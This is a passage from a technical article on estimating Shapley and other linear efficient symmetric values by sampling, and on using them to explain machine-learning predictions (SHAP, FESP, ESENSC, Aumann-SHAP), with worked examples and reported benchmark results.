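- v(N)/n − b(s)·v(S)/[q(s)·(n − s)] for each outsider.

The final estimate is the average over all draws. In each draw, the members' total gain equals the outsiders' total loss, so the estimated payoffs add up to v(N) even if the sample is small. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (2026) uses this property for the Shapley value, with coalitions drawn uniformly from all possible coalitions. With 20 players, however, uniform draws almost never produce a single-player coalition, because only 20 of the more than a million coalitions have one player. Drawing the size first, and then a coalition of that size, is usually better.

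Let Q(s) be the mean of v(S)² over all coalitions of size s. After T independent draws, the expected sum of the squared errors in the payoffs is

(1/T) · [n · the sum over s of b(s)²·Q(s)/(q(s)·s(n − s)) − R],

where R is the sum of the squared differences between the correct payoffs and v(N)/n. Li and colleagues give this formula for semivalues, and the same calculation gives it for LES values. Since R doesn't depend on how we sample, the best choice is to make q(s) proportional to

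|b(s)| · √(Q(s)/[s(n − s)]).

A size with a small weight thus gets few draws, and a size with weight 0 gets none.

In the workshop game, let q(1) = q(2) = 1/2. If we draw the owner and the salesman, who earn 30 together, the Shapley estimate is (40, 40, −50), while the correct payoffs are (21, 9, 0). The estimates from the six possible draws average to the correct payoffs, but the expected squared error of one draw is 966.

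We can reduce this error by subtracting the same amount f(s) from the worth of every sampled coalition of size s. If a coalition's worth depends only on its size, every LES value divides v(N) equally. A game with worths f(s) for the smaller coalitions and 0 for the whole group therefore gives everyone 0, and subtracting it changes no payoff. Li and colleagues prove this for the Shapley value, and it also holds for every other LES value. It does not hold for semivalues in general, because they can give players nonzero payoffs in such a game.

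Subtracting the mean worth at each size works best, because Q(s) then becomes the variance of the worths. In the workshop, the means are 4 for single players and 14 for pairs. Subtracting them lowers the expected squared error from 966 to 330, and choosing the best probabilities lowers it further to 263. The gain can be much larger when the worths are large but vary little. If coalitions of ten players earn 1,000 on average with a standard deviation of 10, subtracting 1,000 reduces Q(10) from 1,000,100 to 100.

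In practice, we have to estimate the means too. If we use the same draws for the means and the payoffs, the estimate may be slightly biased. One remedy is to split the sample and use the means from one half to correct the other.

### How many draws are enough

Suppose all worths lie between −C and C, and let

K = [the sum over s of |b(s)|/√(s(n − s))]².

If q(s) is proportional to |b(s)|/√(s(n − s)), the expected squared error is at most nKC²/T. For the Shapley value, K is always less than π². The number of draws needed for a given total error therefore grows only in proportion to the number of players, even though the number of coalitions doubles with each new player.

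Li and colleagues also show that, for small enough e, 4nKC²·ln(2/δ)/e² draws are enough to keep the square root of the summed squared errors below e with probability 1 − δ. They prove this for semivalues, including the Shapley value, but their argument also covers the other LES values because, with the probabilities above, the squares of the factors that multiply v(S) have the same sum for every coalition S.

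For the Shapley value with 20 players and C = 1, K is about 6.2. About 12,400 draws are enough for an expected squared error of 0.01. To keep the total error below 0.1 with 95% probability, the bound requires about 182,000 draws, a sixth of the full list. Both figures are cautious because they cover the worst possible game.

For the solidarity value, K is only 0.146, so about 4,300 draws are enough for the same guarantee. The Shapley value needs 42 times as many, because the solidarity value's weights are small for most coalition sizes. Exact computation takes the same number of lookups for both values. However, the solidarity payoffs are also closer together, so telling players apart requires more precise estimates. If one of 20 players produces everything, the gap between this player and the others is about seven times smaller than under the Shapley value, and measuring it to within the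 same percentage takes about as many draws for either value.

We can also use existing Shapley software for other LES values by giving it the rescaled worths b(s)·v(S), since an LES value is the Shapley value of the game with these worths. If all the weights b(s) lie between −1 and 1, the rescaled worths stay between −C and C, so any error bound that depends only on C still applies.

### Pairs and regressions

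Many estimators look up each coalition together with its complement. Li and colleagues show that for the Shapley value, this reduces the error for the same number of lookups whenever the worths never change sign. It can increase the error if coalitions with high positive worths tend to have complements with very negative worths. The same calculation applies to self-dual LES values, which give a coalition and its complement the same weight. For ES, looking up the complements doesn't help, because coalitions of size n − 1 have weight 0.

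Another approach is to fit payoffs to the sampled worths by regression, because the Shapley value is a weighted best fit to the worths of all coalitions. KernelSHAP, a popular method for explaining the predictions of machine learning models, uses this approach. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2025) improves KernelSHAP by sampling coalitions according to their leverage, which measures how strongly a coalition's worth can affect the fit. The paper proves that a coalition of size s has leverage 1/C(n, s), so all sizes should be equally likely to be sampled, whereas KernelSHAP favours very small and very large coalitions.

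The method comes close to the best possible fit with a number of lookups that grows like n·log n. The error in the payoffs also depends on how well any payoffs can fit the game. If each coalition earns the sum of its members' stand-alone worths, a small sample gives the exact payoffs, but the error may be larger if players strongly affect one another's contributions.

This method extends to the other least-squares values. For a fit with weights m(s), the leverage of a coalition is m(s)·s(n − s)/(n·M), where M is the constant from the best-fit formula. Substituting the relation between m and b gives b(s)/C(n, s), so we should choose size s with probability b(s)/(n − 1). For ES, this means sampling only single players, but there is little reason to sample when there are only n of them to look up.

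In the earlier article *Faster Approximation of Probabilistic and Distributional Values via Least Squares*, Li and Yu (2024) use the worths of the coalitions that contain a player to estimate that player's payoff up to an amount that is the same for everyone. For the Shapley value, v(N) determines this amount. For semivalues that aren't efficient, they add an artificial null player, whose payoff must be 0, and measure the other payoffs relative to that player's. LES values are efficient, so they don't need the null player.

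*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that for large samples, the error of both averages and regressions depends mainly on how often each coalition is drawn and which simpler game h is used to approximate v. The game h is explicit in some methods and implicit in others. By linearity, φ(v) = φ(h) + φ(v − h), so we can calculate φ(h) exactly and use sampling only to estimate φ(v − h).

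For example, h could give every coalition the sum of its members' fixed incomes. A semivalue then pays each player their own income, whereas an LES value without covariance redistributes part of it. Adapting such an estimator to the solidarity value therefore requires changing this step. Subtracting h before rescaling the worths is also better than fitting incomes to the rescaled worths, because a game that was a sum of incomes is no longer one after rescaling.

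### Results on test games

Musco and Witter compared their method with KernelSHAP on eight datasets with 4 to 101 players, using games for which a special algorithm gives the exact Shapley payoffs. With 101 players and ten lookups per player, the mean squared error relative to the squared payoffs was 0.12 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.023 for an optimised version and 0.016 for their own method. Much of their method's improvement over basic KernelSHAP came from pairing coalitions with their complements and not drawing the same coalition twice, which the optimised version also does.

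Li and colleagues tested their estimator, which subtracts the same constant at every coalition size, on twelve datasets with up to 3,072 players. It did consistently well for semivalues other than the Shapley value. For the Shapley value, a version of KernelSHAP that subtracts an amount proportional to coalition size was sometimes much better. This result supports subtracting a separate amount for each size.

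Liu and colleagues use 20% of the lookups to learn which sizes have large unexplained differences, then sample those sizes more often. On sums of unanimity games with 40 players, their method had a smaller error than three leading estimators that used equally complex approximations h. Its advantage over the closest competitor shrank as single players and pairs accounted for more of the game, which makes sense because h then leaves less to sample. In six tests based on five real datasets, with 16 to 101 players, their method had the lowest error for most numbers of lookups. The calculations took little time compared with the lookups.

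Two other results show that no estimator is best for every game. Pelegrina and colleagues look up all coalitions of sizes 1, 2, n − 2 and n − 1, sample the other sizes, and fit a 3-additive game to the results. Their method beat KernelSHAP on four of six datasets, but KernelSHAP did better on the other two until the sample was large. Mayer and Wüthrich compared KernelSHAP with sampling whole orders of arrival, using each order together with its reverse. In a ten-player game, a pair of orders gave a smaller error than a pair of coalitions but took ten times as many lookups. For the same number of lookups, KernelSHAP was more accurate.

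Using orders of arrival to estimate the Shapley value has an advantage when a game consists of separate games played by different groups, because even a single order gives each group its exact total. This isn't true of the solidarity value, under which newcomers share their contributions with members of other groups who have already arrived.

All these tests concern the Shapley value or other semivalues, so the accuracy of the adapted estimators for other LES values is still unknown. The sums of unanimity games that Liu and colleagues use would be good first test cases, since the egalitarian coefficients give the exact payoffs of every LES value in these games.

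## Dividing a model's prediction among its inputs

People mostly use KernelSHAP and similar estimators to explain why a trained model made a particular prediction. A bank, for example, may want to know how much an applicant's income and credit history each contributed to a score. The model's inputs, called features, become the players of a game, and a value divides the prediction among them.

### From a prediction to a game

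Let f be the model and x the case to explain. The worth of a coalition S of features is the expected output when we know only those features:

v(S) = the average of f over cases that take the features in S from x and all other features from a reference data set.

The empty coalition's worth is the model's average prediction, which is usually not 0. We therefore subtract it from every coalition's worth, so the amount to divide among the features is f(x) minus the average prediction. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is the Shapley value of this game.

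Suppose a model adds 12 to a house's price for a garden, and another 18 if the house has both a garden and a view. It ignores the third feature, a red door. We want to explain its prediction of 30 for a house with all three features, using a single reference house that has none of them. The worths are then the same as in the workshop game, with the garden as the owner, the view as the salesman and the door as player 3. SHAP gives 21 to the garden, 9 to the view and 0 to the door.

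The null player requirement is much easier to defend for a model's inputs than for people. The solidarity value would give the door 19/3, but a door has no needs, and readers would wrongly infer from the score that the model uses the door's colour.

The result also depends on the reference data. If every combination of garden and view is equally common, the average prediction is 10.5. SHAP then divides 19.5 among the features, giving them 12.75, 6.75 and 0.

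Another version of the game averages only over reference cases that match x on the features in S. Suppose that houses in the data have a red door exactly when they have a garden. Either feature then determines the other, so the two are interchangeable in the game. SHAP gives (6, 7.5, 6), so the door gets 6 although the model ignores it. Any other LES value must also give the garden and the door equal amounts, so no choice of weights can credit the garden without crediting the door.

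### FESP

Condevaux, Harispe and Mussard (2022), in *Fair and Efficient Alternatives to Shapley-Based Attribution Methods*, proposed two rules that need far fewer worths than SHAP. One is ES. The other is their own Fair-Efficient-Symmetric-Perturbation rule, or FESP, which pays feature j

w·v({j}) − (1 − w)·v(N without j).

Let A be the sum of the stand-alone worths and B the sum of the worths v(N without k) over all features k. FESP sets w = [v(N) + B]/(A + B). The payoffs then add up to wA − (1 − w)B = w(A + B) − B = v(N), so FESP is efficient. It is also symmetric and requires only 2n + 1 worths.

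However, FESP isn't an LES value, because w changes with the game. In the house example with one reference house, the prediction is the sum of two parts, 12 for the garden and 18 for the garden and view together. FESP divides the first part as (12, 0, 0), with w = 1, and the second as (0, 0, 18), with w = 2. These divisions add up to (12, 0, 18), but for the whole game w is 4/3 and FESP gives (16, 4, 10).

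These payoffs are also bad explanations. FESP gives the door more than the view, and it gives the door everything that the garden and the view achieve only together. FESP satisfies fair treatment, or desirability, in general only if w lies between 0 and 1, although Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026) credit it with this property in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. If A + B is positive, w is above 1 whenever v(N) exceeds the sum of the stand-alone worths.

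Leaving the average prediction in the worths can hide the problem, because A then includes the average n times, while v(N) includes it only once. If all combinations of garden and view are equally common, w falls to 0.85 and FESP gives about (15.7, 9.7, 4.6). The order is now right, but the door still gets a positive score.

Condevaux and colleagues tested both rules on image and text classifiers and report that the rules produced better attribution maps than leading methods. An attribution map shows how much each part of an image or text contributed to the model's decision. This result is a reason to take ES seriously, since ES is linear and doesn't have FESP's variable weight.

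### ESENSC

*ESENSC* (Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the average of the ES and ENSC values, which is itself an LES value. This average equals SHAP if no coalition of three or more features has a non-zero dividend, but otherwise it can give a null player a non-zero payoff. For example, if three features raise the prediction by 1 only when all three are present, and a fourth does nothing, the average gives 0.375 to each of the three and −0.125 to the fourth.

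ESENSC corrects this as follows:

1. Give each feature j half of [v({j}) − v(∅)] + [v(N) − v(N without j)].
2. Call a feature active if at least one of the two differences in brackets is not 0.
3. Divide whatever remains of v(N) − v(∅), which may be negative, equally among the active features. The others get 0.

In the example, the first three features start with 0.5 each. The remainder is −0.5, so each ends with 1/3, as under SHAP. The rule needs the worths of the empty coalition, the single features, the coalitions missing one feature, and the whole group. That makes 2n + 2 worths, or 34 for 16 features, compared with 65,536 for exact SHAP.

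Because of the correction, ESENSC is not an LES value. It is efficient and symmetric and gives null players 0, but it differs from the Shapley value in some games, so by Shapley's theorem it can't be linear.

We can see this by adding a second game, in which the fourth feature raises the prediction by 1 on its own. ESENSC gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) in the first game and (0, 0, 0, 1) in the second. In the combined game all four features are active, so they share the remainder of −0.5 and get (0.375, 0.375, 0.375, 0.875).

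The rule is also discontinuous. If the fourth feature's own effect is a tiny positive number e, its payoff is e − 0.125, but if the effect is exactly 0, its payoff is 0. A neural network's output usually depends at least slightly on every input feature, so all the features are typically active. ESENSC is then the average of ES and the ENSC value, and a feature with almost no effect can still get a noticeable score.

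A more serious problem is that important features can be inactive. Suppose a model raises an alarm, with output 1, when at least two of three sensors report smoke. All three report it, and in the reference case none do. One sensor alone has no effect, and neither does removing one from the full set, so no feature is active and ESENSC is undefined. If a fourth feature adds 0.1 by itself, it is the only active one and gets the entire output of 1.1.

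| Rule | Each sensor | Fourth feature |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.333 | 0.1 |
| Average of ES and ENSC | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| ESENSC | 0 | 1.1 |

### The five axioms of ESENSC

Hiraki and colleagues prove that for any number of features except three, ESENSC is the only rule that satisfies five axioms on games with at least one active feature:

- Efficiency.
- The null player requirement.
- Restricted differential marginality. If replacing feature j with feature i changes every coalition's worth by the same amount in two games, the difference between their payoffs is the same in both. This applies only if i and j are active and both games have the same active features.
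- Pairwise interaction splitting. If only single features and pairs have dividends, each feature gets its own dividend plus half of the dividend of each pair it belongs to.
- Information parsimony. The payoffs depend on at most 2n + 2 worths.

SHAP satisfies the first four but fails the fifth when there are four or more features. With three features it also satisfies the fifth, because 2n + 2 then equals the total number of coalitions. With one or two features, ESENSC and SHAP are the same.

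The proof shows the source of the mistake about the sensors. The first four axioms make the payoffs depend on all coalitions of sizes 0, 1, n − 1 and n. With four or more features, there are 2n + 2 such coalitions, which is the maximum allowed, so the payoffs can't depend on any others. We can therefore change the worths of the other coalitions without affecting the payoffs, and we can do so in a way that makes any given inactive feature a null player. Its payoff must then be 0, so it must also have been 0 before the change.

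The theorem shows precisely what we lose by limiting computation. It is a weaker argument for using ESENSC as an explanation, because the limit concerns only the amount of information, and the axiom on pairs already requires agreement with SHAP in the simplest games. Someone who cares more about linearity than about null players can use the uncorrected average, which needs the same worths.

### How close ESENSC comes to SHAP

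Hiraki and colleagues tested ESENSC on the California Housing data, where a model predicts a district's median house value from eight features. They added random-noise features to increase the number of players, and trained a neural network and a boosted-tree model. They measured the total absolute difference from exact SHAP, relative to the total amount divided among the features, and compared the feature rankings.

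With up to 16 features, ESENSC stayed close to exact SHAP on both measures. It did better than many of the usual approximations, including KernelSHAP, which had large errors for the neural network. Rules that divide the prediction in proportion to single effects were unstable, because positive and negative effects can nearly cancel and leave a denominator close to 0. Tests on credit data with 6 to 16 features gave similar results, with rank correlations close to 1.

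Exact SHAP was no longer feasible in the tests with up to 512 features, so they measured only running time, and we don't know how accurate ESENSC was. It needs 1,026 worths for 512 features, and its running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of features. Noise features are also an easy case, because they add players without adding real interactions.

The dividends show when to expect larger errors. If all n features are active, ESENSC gives each feature outside a coalition of size a ≥ 2 a share of (2 − a)/(2n) of the coalition's dividend, whereas SHAP gives it nothing. With 16 features and a dividend of 1 for a coalition of ten, each of the six features outside the coalition receives −0.25. Hiraki and colleagues prove that the error for any feature is at most half the sum of the absolute dividends for coalitions of sizes 3 to n − 1. The good results therefore suggest that those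 dividends were small in these models or mostly cancelled out.

### Steps as players

Belahcen and Mussard instead study how much each feature's change contributes to a change in the model's score. For example, a bank might refuse an applicant but accept the same person with a few features changed, because the score would be higher. A coalition's worth is now the change in the score when only its features change. The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the features that produce it, and uses only the features' values before and after the change.

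Their method, Aumann-SHAP, also uses the joint effects at points between the features' starting and final values. For each dividend of two or more features, it divides each feature's change into m small steps and treats each step as a player. The worth of a set of steps is the joint effect at the point those steps reach. A feature's share of the dividend is the sum of its steps' payoffs.

For example, let the score be x₁x₂² + x₃, and let all three features change from 0 to 1. Features 1 and 2 have a joint dividend of 1. If a set contains p₁ steps of feature 1 and p₂ steps of feature 2, its worth is (p₁/m)·(p₂/m)². Let the steps arrive in random order. A step of feature 1 adds (1/m)·(p₂/m)², where the number p₂ of earlier steps of feature 2 is equally likely to be 0, 1, …, m. Feature 1 has m steps, so its Shapley share is the average of (p₂/m)², which is

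(2m + 1)/(6m) = 1/3 + 1/(6m).

With one step, this share is the usual 1/2. With finer steps, it approaches 1/3 because the score depends more strongly on feature 2. This limit is the Aumann–Shapley value, which adds up each feature's effect along the straight line from the old case to the new one. Belahcen and Mussard prove the same convergence for any smooth model. They report a share of 0.333 for 50 steps, although the exact figure is 0.337.

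Many sets of steps reach the same point, so we can group them by position. With k features of m steps each, there are (m + 1)ᵏ positions, compared with 2ᵏᵐ sets of steps. For three features with four steps each, that is 125 positions instead of 4,096 sets. Computing the Shapley value or the solidarity value then takes on the order of k(m + 1)ᵏ operations, which is still exponential in the number of features. Computing ES takes on the order of k operations.

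But ES takes little compute here because it ignores the path. A joint effect is 0 until every feature has moved, so with at least two features, each step alone is worth 0 and ES gives every step the same amount. If all features have the same number of steps, the result is the equal split that Aumann-SHAP was meant to improve. If feature 2 has twice as many steps as feature 1, ES gives it twice as much, only because we cut its change into more steps.

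The solidarity value has a similar weakness. More steps mean more players, and in large groups this value approaches equal division. In the example, feature 1 gets these shares:

| Value | One step | Two steps | Many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 5/12 | 1/3 |
| Solidarity value | 1/2 | 23/48 | 1/2 |
| ES | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| ENSC value | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

The ENSC value takes little computation and depends only on the last steps of the path. The Shapley value is clearly the best of these four for a path-based explanation.

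### What the steps change in practice

In 17 of 138 credit cases (12.3%), Aumann-SHAP ranked the changed features differently from the equal split. In a heart disease example, three features had a joint dividend of 0.0103. An equal split gives each about 0.0034, while Aumann-SHAP gives cholesterol −0.0044 and the other two 0.0069 and 0.0077. Belahcen and Mussard warn that the wrong sign could mislead doctors, but the dividend is a very small part of the score in one comparison.

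They also tested the rules on an image of a handwritten 1 that turns into a 7 when 109 pixels change. They changed the pixels one at a time, starting with those that a rule ranked highest, and plotted the classifier's probability for a 7 after each change. The area under this curve (AUC) is larger if the probability rises sooner.

| Ranking of the pixels | AUC | Pixels needed for a probability of 50% |
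|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, ten steps per pixel | 0.893 | 4 |
| Shapley value, whole pixels | 0.892 | 5 |
| ES | 0.876 | 5 |
| Size of the pixel's change | 0.582 | 14 |
| Random | 0.109 | – |

The steps made almost no difference here. The ES result must come from the game whose players are whole pixels, because dividing each joint effect by ES with equal numbers of steps would reproduce the second line.

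ES did remarkably well for so little computation. It needs 110 worths, while the step version used 200 random orders of 1,090 steps, or about 218,000 worths. However, the equal surplus doesn't affect the ranking, so this test shows only that the effects of single pixels are a good guide to which ones to change first. A mixture of ES and equal division would get the same AUC as long as ES has a positive weight.

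### Whether SHAP is the right target

Closeness to SHAP is a sensible test for anyone who wants SHAP scores with less computation, but a close approximation also has SHAP's faults. In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) argue that Shapley's axioms do little to justify SHAP, because the axioms concern only how we divide the worths, and no division can correct badly chosen worths. They consider efficiency the essential property because it ties the scores to the quantity we want to explain.

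In one of their examples, the model is X₁ + X₂ and its two inputs are independent. A third feature has correlation ρ with X₁, but the model ignores it. A coalition's worth is the fraction of the output's variance that its features explain. The Shapley value gives the third feature ρ²/4, while proportional marginal effects, a non-linear rule, give it 0. The table shows the scores for ρ = 0.8.

| Rule | X₁ | X₂ | Ignored feature |
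|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| ES | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| ENSC value | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| LES value with b(1) = −2, b(2) = 4 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Proportional marginal effects | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Only one LES value gives the ignored feature 0 for every ρ. We find its weights by setting that feature's payoff to 0 in the general formula. One of the weights is negative, so the value violates desirability. It also gives X₂ far more than X₁, although the two play the same role in the model. No LES value works well here, so we need either different worths or a non-linear rule.

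*The Explanation Game* (2025) likewise locates the problem in the worths, not in the Shapley value. SHAP can give a high score to a feature that makes no difference to the prediction. Suppose a house has a view but no garden, and all combinations of the two features are equally common in the reference data. Without a garden, the model adds nothing to the price, whether or not the house has a view. Yet SHAP gives the view 2.25 and the missing garden −12.75, because a view raises the expected price when we don't know whether the house has a garden.

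We could instead set a coalition's worth to 1 if its features are enough to determine the prediction, and to 0 otherwise. The missing garden is enough by itself, so it gets 1 and the view gets 0. Irrelevant features are null players in games like this, which is a reason to keep the Shapley value, the only LES value that always gives null players 0.

The rule can still matter once we have chosen the worths. *Null importance* (2026) distinguishes a feature's average contribution to coalitions from what the full model would lose without it. In the earlier example where the door reveals the garden, ES gives (8.5, 2.5, 8.5) and the ENSC value gives (3.5, 12.5, 3.5). ES ranks the garden above the view because the garden is more informative on its own. The ENSC value ranks the view first because we lose nothing by removing the garden while we still know the door's colour. Both rankings answer reasonable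 questions, and we can't tell which question the user has from how close a value is to SHAP.

A better test is whether the scores help with the task. Liu, Parilina and Zhao remove the features that a rule ranks highest, retrain the model and measure how much worse it performs. They could compute exact Shapley payoffs in four settings, and the Shapley ranking was the best in only one. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) uses numerical error only to check the calculations, and tests separately whether explanations help analysts make decisions.

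*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) uses five LES values, instead of choosing a single target, to examine which features contribute to differences in a model's outcomes for men and women. It calls a feature unfair if most of the five indicate that it is. In census data on income, all five showed unfairness between the two groups, and most indicated that age put women at a disadvantage. Such agreement can show that a result doesn't depend on one choice of weights. But all five values use the same worths, so they can agree and still be wrong, just as every LES value gives the red door as much as the garden.
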